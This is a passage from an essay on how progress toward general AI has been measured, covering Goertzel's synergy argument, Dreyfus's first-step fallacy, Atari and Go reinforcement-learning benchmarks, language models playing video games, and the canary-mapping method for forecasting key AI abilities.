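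In the discussion under his and Wigmore's post, Goertzel adds the premise that the tester looks only at what a system accomplishes, without knowing its internals or trusting the theory behind it. Someone who accepts a particular design can measure progress by checking which parts work, but this will convince only people who already believe in the design.

The conclusion is convenient for anyone who runs an AGI project, because a team close to success and a team going nowhere would both have little to show. Goertzel and Wigmore anticipated this suspicion, and said that they would love to have a good test to show sceptics and funders. Their comparison with the human brain, that two-thirds of one "may not be much use", also supports their argument less than it seems to. One commenter, Tom Michael, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, pointed out that damage to any of several brain areas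 can impair working memory, because the areas have to work together. That is consistent with synergy, but the fact that people can lose language and keep mathematics is not.

### The monkey and the moon

Goertzel and Wigmore explain why a promising system might score badly. An older objection concerns systems that score well. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel named it the first-step fallacy, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used it against AI researchers for decades. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Dreyfus's definition from 2012. The fallacy is to claim that ever since the first work on computer intelligence "we have been inching along a continuum" that ends in AI, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Hubert's brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing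 on the moon. (The line was already in print in 2007, according to White (2019), in *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”*.)

Mitchell finds the same thinking in descriptions of Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, of Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems", and of the language model GPT-3 as a step toward general intelligence.

The weak form of the objection is that early success doesn't guarantee reaching general intelligence. The strong form is that the two don't lie on a continuum, so narrow successes can't be partway to general intelligence. People often shift from one form to the other.

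Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* warns that starting small works badly for long-tailed problems, in which many of the cases that matter are individually very rare. The strategy often works for other problems, and the article gives the examples of engineers strengthening a bridge to carry a heavier load and children learning to walk on floors before they try sand and ice. Driving is a long-tailed problem. In 2023, the essay *The AI Progress Paradox* described how, after driverless cars had covered millions of miles, people disabled them by putting traffic cones on their hoods. One car drove into a construction site and stopped in wet concrete. Developers could not discover such problems until their cars could handle ordinary streets, so their estimate of the remaining work grew as they made progress.

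The strong form of the argument is a much larger claim. Altitude is a valid scale for both monkeys and rockets, and a monkey in a tree is a few metres closer to the moon. But climbing can't take the monkey past the treetop, and it doesn't help anyone build a rocket. To apply this to AI, a critic has to show that a particular method has a similar limit, and where it is. Dreyfus placed that limit at common sense, the background understanding that people use without noticing.

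In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks also compares human-level AI to the moon, but draws a more careful lesson. He writes that nobody two hundred years ago could have argued convincingly about whether chemical rockets would get there, because nobody knew the relevant facts about chemical reactions and the Earth's gravity. Fireworks did turn out to be a step toward the moon, but an observer at the time could only have guessed that. Without a theory of what intelligence requires, the strong form is a guess too. The AI researcher Seymour Papert had made this complaint as early as 1968 in Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which accuses Dreyfus of treating an inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could.

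### Replies to the two arguments

In an email discussion that followed Goertzel and Wigmore's post, Russell Wallace argued that a single test reveals little because AGI has to perform well in general, and that a compound of many tests would reveal more. Goertzel answered that someone has to decide how much each test counts, and that different weightings would produce different winners. A collection of specialised programs would also outscore an unfinished general system. Adams and colleagues knew this problem as the "big switch statement", in which a simple program recognises the task and hands it to the right specialist. If every specialist scores 40 on its own test, the collection averages 40 however many tests there are.

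A collection of specialists can't easily handle a task that nobody prepared for. Goertzel accepted that a wide variety of unfamiliar tasks, kept secret until the test, might resist this kind of gaming. The road map recommends a milder version of this, with a few dozen fairly broad tasks in, say, an arbitrary preschool rather than one that developers know in advance. Goertzel also predicted that most AGI programs would do very poorly on the secret test until they reached a critical level of completeness, then make a large jump, and after that improve steadily.

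These objections to a bundle of programs may also be too strong. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) describes generality as performing well across a broad range of tasks, and questions whether intelligence-style benchmarks measure anything stable beyond that. If generality is just breadth, a bundle that could do everything would be general however it was built, though it would still have to handle tasks its builders had not foreseen.

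Another reply is to study how a system acquired its skill. Richard Loosemore, commenting on the post by Goertzel and Wigmore, said he would be interested in a coffee-making robot only if it had learned a series of skills up to and including that one. Goertzel objected that a programmer could install the finished skill and have the machine reveal it gradually. This would fool someone watching a recording, but would be much less likely to fool a tester who chose the lessons and could bring a kitchen gadget invented after the robot was programmed.

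Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig answered Dreyfus in *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter in the 2003 edition of their AI textbook. They argued that his critique applied only to programs that reason logically from facts and rules written by people, without learning. They then went through the problems that the Dreyfus brothers had raised for neural networks. One was that a network needs a human trainer to supply the correct outputs. Russell and Norvig pointed to reinforcement learning, which works from rewards, and to methods that learn without any teacher. Another was that nobody knew how the brain directs its senses toward relevant information. Russell and Norvig cited robots that already used theoretical results on the value of information. They concluded that researchers had addressed many of Dreyfus's concerns in standard designs, which was "evidence of AI's progress, not of its impossibility".

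This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the obstacles were insurmountable. It doesn't quite answer the first-step fallacy, which *Philosophical Foundations* does not mention, because solving these problems counts as progress toward AI only if they lie on the way there. But Dreyfus himself had said that they stood in the way, so he would have to give some credit to a machine that solved them.

In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell also defends starting small. He proposes taking a very restricted machine and a restricted environment and finding the best possible program for that pair, given how much the machine can compute before the world changes. Researchers could then presumably move on to less restricted pairs. The problem would be the same at each stage, only for a richer case, but a method that solves the small cases may still fail on the large ones.

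### Systems trained on everything

Goertzel and Wigmore imagined people building AGI out of parts, and Dreyfus first criticised programs that people had written for particular tasks. A large language model, by contrast, is a single network that developers train on an enormous amount of text, and it gets better at many things at once, well before it can do everything. By 2023 GPT-4 could pass the bar exam, do well in advanced high-school biology and summarise documents, though nobody had built it a component for law or biology.

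Cotra found that AI agents beat experts at one-shot tasks despite weak long-term memory and weak learning on the job. This is strong evidence against the premise that an unfinished system can hardly do anything. If long-term memory and learning on the job are two of the ten components, a system with the other eight is far more useful than the example implies. A defender could reply that they are not among the ten, but then the premise can't be tested until someone lists the components. Language models may also have already made the jump that Goertzel predicted. If they have, measuring progress should by now be much easier, because Goertzel expected steady improvement after the jump.

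The premise that a simpler narrow program wins at any given task is also not always true. It still holds for chess, where the Queen system plays worse than the specialised network inside it. But although specialised mathematical software had been available for decades, a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis by working with a general language model that used a proof checker as a tool. Narrow programs win at some tasks, and nobody knows in advance which ones, so any single milestone task is a risky sign of AGI.

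Goertzel's point about testers who see only results has held up best. According to *The AI Progress Paradox*, almost anyone would have said a few years earlier that passing the biology exam required substantial reasoning. GPT-4 apparently passed it with shallow reasoning and vast knowledge. Although nobody wrote a big switch statement for GPT-4, a network might learn many separate tricks that add up to something similar, and its exam results would look much the same as if it had reasoned more deeply. Unfamiliar tasks remain the best way to distinguish such tricks from deeper reasoning.

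*The AI Progress Paradox* also doubts that improvement on many tasks means improvement in general. It argues that GPT-4 succeeded only at one kind of task, which needed no context and which a qualified person could finish in a few minutes without backtracking. Nobody expects a tennis player who wins all four Grand Slam tournaments to win the Tour de France. On the basis of this reading, which was reasonable in 2023, the essay doubted that models like GPT-4 would soon do large-scale, open-ended creative work. The Riemann proof, which took months, is work of that kind, even with a mathematician guiding it. The essay's narrower claim, that enlarging the models of 2023 would not by itself lead to AGI, is harder to judge because developers have since also trained models to reason at length before answering.

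Whether the strong form of Dreyfus's objection holds depends on the method. White reports that in 1965 Dreyfus sorted problems into four types and held that one of them lay beyond machines in principle. That type included recognising distorted patterns and handling language whose meaning depends on context. Language models routinely handle metaphor and ambiguity, so this was not a barrier to machines in general. It may well have been one for the rule-based programs Dreyfus was attacking, which contributed little to the systems that eventually succeeded. Those programs may have been making progress that could never lead to general AI. Broad improvement is good evidence that language models have not yet reached their limit. The weak form of the objection still stands, because no number of successes can show that the same method will handle the remaining problems.

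Broadly trained models also gained abilities in a different order from the one in the 2012 landscape. Adams and colleagues left their areas of competence unordered, but they arranged the scenarios by the stages of a child's development. GPT-4 passed a professional exam for adults but could not lift a kettle, which a ten-year-old can do. Mitchell quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to get computers to do well on adult intelligence tests and very hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He thought this was because seeing and moving had evolved over a billion years, and deliberate reasoning over far less time. If he is right, a program that has mastered the seven areas that need no body is halfway down the list, but its developers may have much more than half of the work left.

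## Atari and Go: from winning one game to learning many

Deep Blue's chess knowledge was useless even for checkers, so its victory was weak evidence of progress toward general AI. In the 2010s, researchers began to write a single learning method with as little knowledge of any particular game as they could, and to count how many games it learned to play well.

### A console full of tests

In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) turned the Atari 2600, a 1977 home video-game console with more than 500 games, into a test of general competence. They wanted tasks that varied widely, resembled problems a program might face in practice, and were designed by someone other than the experimenters, who might favour tasks that suited their own methods. Atari games met the last requirement because their designers had made them only to entertain people.

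The software imitates the console. It produces a screen of 160 by 210 pixels sixty times per second of play, and the program under test chooses among 18 joystick actions. Any change in the game's score is the program's reward. The software can run about a hundred times faster than the real console, so a program can play a day's worth of a game in under 15 minutes.

Bellemare and colleagues adjusted their methods on five games and then tested them on fifty others, drawn at random from a longer list. At least one method, designed to pick out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five games but much worse on the rest. Learning programs beat simple baselines, such as pressing buttons at random, on 40 of the 55 games. In Tennis, a program that did not play beat all the learners because it lost no points.

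### How DQN learns from the screen

Those early programs relied on features that people had designed, such as whether a given colour appeared in a given part of the screen. In 2015 the AI company DeepMind published a method called the deep Q-network (DQN) that learned its own features from the pixels. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) credits it as the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large fraction of the games.

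DQN takes the four most recent screens as input, because a single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving. A neural network turns them into one number for each joystick action. Each number, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), estimates how much reward the program will collect from situation *s* onward if it takes action *a* now and plays well afterwards. DQN usually picks the action with the highest number, but sometimes tries a random action to test its effect.

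It learns by comparing each estimate with one it makes a moment later. After taking action *a* and receiving reward *r*, the program is in a new situation *s′* and calculates

target = *r* + *γ* × max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

The maximum is over the actions *a′* available next, and the discount factor *γ*, which was 0.99 in DQN, makes later rewards count for slightly less. Suppose the network's estimate for moving left is 2.0, the move earns no points, and the highest estimate on the next screen is 3.0. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 2.97, so training raises the estimate from 2.0 toward 2.97. When a move earns points, the estimates for the moves that led to it gradually rise too.

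DeepMind added two safeguards. Consecutive screens look almost alike, so the program stores its past experience and trains on random samples of it. It also calculates targets with an older copy of the network, because targets that shifted with every update would make learning unstable.

DQN was trained separately on 49 games, with the same design and settings for each. It reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's level on 29 of them. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb down ladders, jump a skull and reach a key before earning any points. Random button-pressing almost never gets that far, so DQN had nothing to learn from.

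### Scoring programs against people

A thousand points is a triumph in one Atari game and a poor start in another, so researchers rescale the scores:

human-normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) gives Skiing scores of −17,098.1 for random play and −4,336.9 for the human. A program that scored −10,000 would be 56% of the way from random play to the human, since (−10,000 + 17,098.1) / (−4,336.9 + 17,098.1) = 0.56. A perfect run, at −3,272, would score only 108%.

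Scores on Beam Rider can go far higher. DeepMind's MuZero scored 27,469% on it, which added 482 percentage points to its average over 57 games. MuZero did no better than random play on Venture, but reaching human level there would have added less than two points to the average. Badia and colleagues therefore also report an average in which no game can count for more than 100%. R2D2 and NGU in the table are earlier DeepMind programs.

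| Program | Average | Average with each game capped at 100% | Games above the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 5,662% | 89.9% | 51 |
| R2D2 | 4,622% | 94.3% | 52 |
| NGU | 3,422% | 95.1% | 51 |
| Agent57 | 4,766% | 100% | 57 |

MuZero has the best average and the worst capped average.

The result also depends on which human the program is compared with. The expert whose scores researchers normally use got 753 on Bank Heist, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports an average of 269 for ordinary players. A program that scored 500 would be at about 66% when compared with the expert and about 191% when compared with the ordinary players.

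### Agent57 and forty years of Skiing

Agent57 was the first program to beat the human score on all 57 games in the standard set. For games like Montezuma's Revenge, it receives a bonus reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already encountered, which keeps it exploring when it isn't earning points.

Skiing is difficult for a different reason. The program receives its time, including a five-second penalty for each missed gate, only at the end of the run. At a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 1,000 steps away shrinks to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, of its size, so it has almost no effect on what the program learns. At 0.9999, the penalty keeps about 90% of its size, but using that value for every game makes learning unstable. Agent57 therefore trains 32 strategies with different discount factors and amounts of exploration, and tracks which ones score best on the current game.

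The agents played far more than DeepMind's professional tester, who had practised each game for about two hours. DQN trained on each game for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. Agent57 passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames per game, or more than two and a half years of play. On Skiing, it took 78 billion frames, or 41 years.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

The methods that worked in chess had produced poor Go programs. DeepMind's AlphaGo instead learned both which moves to search and how to evaluate positions. One neural network, trained on about 30 million positions from the games of strong human players, predicts which moves are worth considering. Another, trained on games that AlphaGo played against itself, estimates the chance of winning from a given position. The search repeatedly follows a promising line of play, estimates who is ahead at the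 end of it, and updates its ratings of the moves in that line. Chess programmers had abandoned this kind of selective search in the 1970s, but AlphaGo chose moves and judged positions accurately enough that it could evaluate thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. DeepMind then built three successors, each of which learned with less human help than the one before.

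| System | Learned from | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Human games, then games against itself | The rules and some knowledge of Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Games against itself | The rules and the symmetry of the board |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Games against itself | The rules |
| MuZero (2019) | Its own play | The moves available in the current position |

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, starting from random play. After each game, its network trained to predict the moves that its search had selected and who had won, and the improved network then guided the search in later games. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

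AlphaZero dropped a trick specific to Go, which relied on rotated and mirrored boards being equivalent. DeepMind could then use the same method for chess and the Japanese game shogi. But to plan ahead, AlphaZero still needed the rules to work out what position each move would lead to.

MuZero taught itself to predict the consequences of moves. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how MuZero converts a board or an Atari screen into an internal representation and then plans using its own predictions. It was superhuman at all three board games and set new records on Atari. MuZero still trained on the real games, which enforced the rules.

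### What experts had expected

In 1997, shortly after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go. By 2014 Go programs were much stronger, and Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best, told Wired that it would take maybe ten years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom arrived at about the same figure by extending the recent rate of improvement. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later. Lee had expected to win 5–0 or 4–1.

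The ten-year forecasts were sensible extrapolations from existing programs, but they failed because DeepMind changed the method. Extra hardware helped, though even on a single machine AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. As with chess, having a clear goal did not make it easy to predict when a program would reach it.

### Brittleness, practice and perfect simulators

Critics doubted that these programs understood the games they had mastered. In 2017 researchers at the AI company Vicarious trained a program to play Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. When they moved the paddle slightly higher on the screen, the program's score collapsed. Programs could also do well by memorising a sequence of button presses, because Atari games respond identically to identical inputs. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommended that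 the game software sometimes repeat the program's previous action instead of the one it had just chosen, so that a memorised sequence would fail.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* describes tests of people and trained programs on versions of Atari games that should be easier than the originals. People coped well, with their average score rising from 115 to 360 in Amidar and slipping only from 269 to 242 in Bank Heist. Trained programs often did much worse on the simplified games, which suggests they had relied on accidental features of the originals.

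Go programs had a similar problem. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against KataGo, a superhuman program that uses AlphaZero's methods. The opponents won more than 97% of their games without playing Go well. They lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the ring because KataGo did not recognise the danger. Human experts learned the trick and used it without a computer's help. KataGo remained vulnerable even after further training against the attack. A professional might fall for the trick once or twice before working out what was going wrong, but KataGo does not learn between games, so the attack keeps working.

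Another common objection is the amount of practice these programs need. Katja Grace and colleagues, who surveyed AI researchers in 2016, estimated that Lee had played perhaps 50,000 games in his life. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million, about a hundred times as many. On Atari, later programs have greatly reduced the gap. Agent57 scored 2,778 on Asterix after a billion frames and 763,477 after 90 billion, while the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) scored 861,781 after 200 million frames. The 2022 agent beat the human on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. By 2021 EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, had passed the human median with two hours of practice per game, though on an easier set of 26 games.

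Two hours also understates the experience people bring to a game, so a fair figure for comparison is somewhere between two hours and a lifetime. People already know that ladders are for climbing and that skulls probably mean danger. When Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) redrew a simple game so that its objects no longer looked familiar, the time people took to finish it rose from about two minutes to more than twenty.

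Agent57 was also trained separately on each game, and a network trained on Pong could not play Skiing. If Agent57 was a precursor to AGI, it was because DeepMind used one general method to train all 57 specialized networks.

Games come with perfect simulators. Bellemare and colleagues tried a search program that could save an Atari game, test some moves and rewind. It scored 290,700 on Asterix, compared with 987 for their best learner. AlphaZero was given the rules of its games, so it could also test moves before choosing one. MuZero could plan without rewinding. But it still practised in games that ran faster than real time and restarted without harm whenever it lost, whereas a robot or a company usually can't start again after a serious mistake.

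### Did the methods carry over?

Defenders of this research reply that its methods reappeared in more general systems. The best evidence for this is reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using rewards inferred from people's judgements about which of two short clips showed better behaviour. OpenAI later used the same approach to make language models follow instructions, which led to ChatGPT. The algorithm it used for this, PPO, had also been tested on Atari games.

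Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train language models to reason, often on mathematics and programming problems whose answers software can check. The result of the check serves as the reward, as the score did in Atari games. DeepMind's AlphaProof was even more similar to the work on Go. It combined a language model with AlphaZero's method of learning from search, and used the proof checker Lean to determine which steps were valid. In 2024, it helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

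The reply is therefore strong for reinforcement learning but weaker for the other techniques. Most language models don't estimate the value of every action as DQN did, and self-play and tree search have mattered less to them than to AlphaZero. More importantly, language models became broad by training on text. Reinforcement learning improved systems that were already broad, and nothing in the Atari scores suggested that text would provide that breadth. Unlike Deep Blue, the Atari and Go programs contributed a component of later general systems, but someone following the count from 51 games to 57 would have learned very little about how close those systems were.

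### Language models pick up the controller

A language model can attempt a game without training specific to it, so each game no longer needs its own specialist system. Pokémon became a popular test because it takes many hours and requires planning, navigation and a lot of reading. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, recalls that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to finish Pokémon Red on a public stream in 2025, even with the help of an on-screen overlay. In *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of varied video games, scores on the same game ranged from 0 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 83.3 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini did equally well with or without pictures, because the harness described the game to it in text.

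In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, from screenshots alone. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (Hu, 2026) describes a harness that gave the model only the current screen, its own notes and summaries, and a tool for pressing buttons. With this harness, Fable 5 won the first of the game's eight badges after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40.

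Hu then read the model's reasoning and found that Fable 5 had written that it would need to fetch an item called Oak's Parcel. It wrote this 141 turns before the game mentioned the parcel, although its instructions told it not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games. In Pokémon Crystal, which is less thoroughly documented, the same model and harness spent 763 turns, including several restarts, without getting past an early road. Hu concludes that Fable 5 was navigating FireRed largely from memory. With one run of each game, the difference in progress could have other causes, but the early mention of the parcel is hard to explain except as contamination, which is not usually so visible.

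Games that change with every attempt reduce the problem. NetHack generates a new dungeon each time and is notoriously hard to finish. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won it on the third attempt, on September 21, 2026, after 37,140 game turns. Kenny had spent months designing a harness by hand, but Astra wrote the one that worked. The run was open-book, and Astra could even consult the game's source code. This gave it detailed information about the rules, but it could not have memorised a newly generated map.

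The research organisation Epoch AI used a sequel to check whether models were relying on prior knowledge of a game. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the card-based strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model won 20% of runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. Astra won 17% at that setting and 35% at the hardest setting of Slay the Spire 2, which came out in 2026. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a model that depended on old strategy guides would probably have done badly on the new game.

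Models can also play one another. In *A Multi-Agent Pokemon Tournament for Evaluating Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Yashwanth and C (2025) ran a knockout tournament of Pokémon battles and recorded each model's reasons for choosing its team and moves. Because one loss eliminates a model and luck affects the battles, the recorded reasons are more informative than the final ranking.

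Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GameStore*, propose testing AI on every game people might design for other people to play. They argue that human games together exercise most of the skills people need in life. For their initial set, a language model adapted 100 games from popular titles on Apple's App Store and Steam, and people played each version and asked for corrections. They keep 90 of the games private to prevent contamination.

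Ying and colleagues compared seven models with 106 people, giving each player two minutes of game time. With the human median set at 100, the best model scored 8.5. This is a geometric mean that counts any game score below 1 as 1, so failures lower it more than they would lower the ordinary Atari average. A model that matched people on half the games and scored 1 on the others would get 10. The models scored below 1 on 30–40% of the games and typically between 10 and 30 on the rest. They struggled most when they had to remember things, plan ahead or work out unexplained rules. Slow reactions don't seem to be the main reason, because the game paused while the models thought and they did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games. All seven models date from 2025, before the rapid improvement at Slay the Spire, so the gap has probably narrowed since.

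None of these tests directly measures whether a model gets better with practice, which was the point of DQN. Epoch AI tests this with Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game that models play repeatedly. When it launched the test, Epoch AI saw little evidence that models learned from experience. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Epoch AI estimates that each playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours, so ten would take 20 to 40 hours.

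## The canary study: which abilities unlock others

An Atari average gives every game equal weight, but some abilities may deserve more weight because they probably make many others easier to reach. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2020) proposed a method for finding these abilities before AI systems have them. It called them canaries because progress on one would warn of faster progress on other components of general AI.

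### What surveys of dates leave out

Researchers who wanted to forecast AI progress had mostly asked experts for dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such survey. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, and when machines would outperform people at everything. Respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each question they received. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. They compared the results with similar surveys from 2016 and 2022.

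| Survey | Machines outperform people at every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for 21 of 32 individual tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. But of the 18 tasks that also appeared in the 2016 survey, 15 had moved later since then. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers surveyed in 2019 expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents did.

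The wording of a question can change forecasts more than a year of news does. In 2023, respondents who named the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. The table's two columns are also hard to reconcile, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Sarma and colleagues treat the later date as including the time businesses need to deploy machines, but respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

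Respondents in 2023 expected all but six of the 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years. One of the six was solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Alpöge and Claude proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in 2026.

Cremer and Whittlestone wrote before the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but their criticisms apply to those surveys too. Few AI researchers have any training in forecasting, and they disagree widely. A survey of dates doesn't show why they disagree, what would change their minds, or what to watch for in the meantime. Narrower questions help only a little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with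 outstanding forecasting records), and 2037 among the public. These forecasts can be checked against events, but the dates alone don't show what each group assumed.

### From interviews to arrows

Cremer and Whittlestone's method starts with an endpoint, for which they chose high-level machine intelligence. They defined this as AI that performs like an average adult on the cognitive measures that matter for economically relevant tasks, which is a much lower bar than outperforming everyone at everything.

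They then used interviews with 25 experts, 14 of them in machine learning and computer science and the others in fields such as psychology, animal cognition, philosophy and neuroscience. Nobody has the expertise to name the milestones on the way to human-level AI, so the interviewer asked about the limits of current methods. One question was what deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would never be able to do. Each limitation became a milestone, so if an expert said that networks could not reason about causes, "causal reasoning" went on the list.

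The next step is to draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B more likely, though A need not guarantee B. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows are the candidate canaries. Here is a five-milestone example, using arrows from their map:

- abstract representations → flexible memory
- flexible memory → continual learning
- flexible memory → reinterpreting old information
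- flexible memory → analogical reasoning

| Milestone | Outgoing arrows | Milestones it leads to, directly or indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract representations | 1 | 4 |
| Flexible memory | 3 | 3 |
| Continual learning | 0 | 0 |
| Reinterpreting old information | 0 | 0 |
| Analogical reasoning | 0 | 0 |

Flexible memory has the most arrows, with three. Abstract representations have only one, although everything else in the example depends on them. Counting direct arrows therefore favours abilities whose effects should appear soon, which is reasonable for a warning sign but can miss more fundamental abilities.

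The count also depends on how finely people divide the list. The full map has another arrow from flexible memory to "learning from dynamic data", meaning a stream of data that keeps changing. Continual learning is defined as learning continuously as new data arrives. Someone who treated the two as the same ability would have to remove one arrow from flexible memory.

A more elaborate version, called a fuzzy cognitive map, scores each milestone from 0 to 1 for how far AI has attained it and gives each arrow a weight for its strength. In the simplest case, if the arrow from memory to continual learning had a weight of 0.8, raising memory by 0.5 would raise continual learning by 0.4. Cremer and Whittlestone left the weights out because the experts had described the limitations too abstractly to justify numbers.

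*Artificial Canaries*, a longer paper by Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), also counts a milestone with few arrows as a canary if it is a bottleneck, the only route to something important. They recommended a low threshold for calling something a canary, because missing the right ability could leave society unprepared, which is worse than wasting some effort watching the wrong one.

### Two candidates

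The interviews produced 34 milestones, from grammar and object permanence to conscious perception. Two had the most outgoing arrows on the 2020 map.

One was symbol-like representation, the ability to break what a system perceives into abstract, separate parts and attach symbols to them. A person who learns that "if A is taller than B, then B is shorter than A" can apply the rule to any two people, because A and B can stand for anyone. Cremer and Whittlestone thought grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory all depended on this ability.

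The other was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge in a form that a system can retrieve, update and use in new situations. They gave a reason for each arrow leading from it to another ability. A system has to retrieve and alter old information to reinterpret it, recall an earlier case to draw an analogy, and remember its actions when the rewards for them come much later. The 2024 reprint of *Artificial Canaries* lists a third candidate, positing unobservables, which means using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

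The experts supplied the limitations, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves. They acknowledged this and called their map one of many possible ones. In the full method, a varied group of experts would build the map together and vote where they disagreed. This might not work, because an earlier survey had found that experts considered many different relationships between milestones plausible, and a more varied group is less likely to agree. A majority vote would produce a map, but it might hide the disagreement that made dates uninformative.

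Agreement may be easier to reach on a narrower endpoint. *Artificial Canaries* also discusses AI that manipulates voters, and suggests asking people who run online influence campaigns what holds them back. They might reply that voters leave the conversation when they realise they are talking to a bot. This limitation is much more concrete than a lack of concept formation, and it would be easier to check whether better language skills removed it.

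### The map in 2026

Language models now have several of the missing abilities. They write grammatical prose, follow the characters and themes of a long story, and answer open-ended questions about pictures. OpenAI's GPT-3 was already writing fluent English in 2020, the year the first canary paper appeared. Mathematical reasoning took longer, but the Riemann proof shows that models can now do it.

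Grammar came before advanced mathematics, but that order does not test the map, because the map shows both depending on symbol-like representations. A test would need to establish whether those representations came first, and nobody was measuring them. Researchers have since found patterns inside language models that correspond to recognisable concepts, but much of that work followed the models' success with language. A canary is no use as a warning if people can detect it only after the abilities it was supposed to predict have appeared.

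Flexible memory is easier to observe, but the result depends on what counts as flexible memory. A language model can use anything in its context window (the text it can take into account at once), and a harness can let it keep notes, so it can store a fact, look it up later and correct it. If that is enough, the arrows look fairly accurate, since notes helped models handle long tasks with delayed rewards. If flexible memory means what a person gains from months in a job, Cotra was right to say in January 2026 that AI agents still lagged behind. The arrows then look less accurate, because models learned to draw analogies and reinterpret information without having flexible memory first. The 2020 definition allows both readings, so success could be claimed either way.

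AI models can now do some continual learning. Epoch AI found that the best models improve over ten playthroughs of a board game. But developers generally fix a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, before releasing it, so what the model learns on one project does not change its weights. Long-term memory also remains a weak point for models in AGI scores based on human abilities.

The map left out the main cause of the broad progress after 2020. Developers trained larger networks on more text, and later used reinforcement learning to improve the networks' reasoning. Many abilities improved together, without a breakthrough in one of them unlocking the rest. Cremer and Whittlestone had given past examples of this. They credited multi-layered learning and stochastic gradient descent, a training algorithm, with rapid progress in speech recognition, translation and image recognition.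 Their definition of a canary allowed for methods like these, but the interviews were about what deep learning could not do, so they produced mostly a list of abilities.

Dependencies can also differ between people and machines. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted developmental psychologists and experts on animals to help with the map because these specialists know the order in which abilities develop. That order is a poor guide to language models, as are the childhood stages in the 2012 road map. Infants learn that hidden objects still exist before they can form a sentence, whereas language models mastered grammar from text alone, before most of them could process an image.

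### When the ability is AI research

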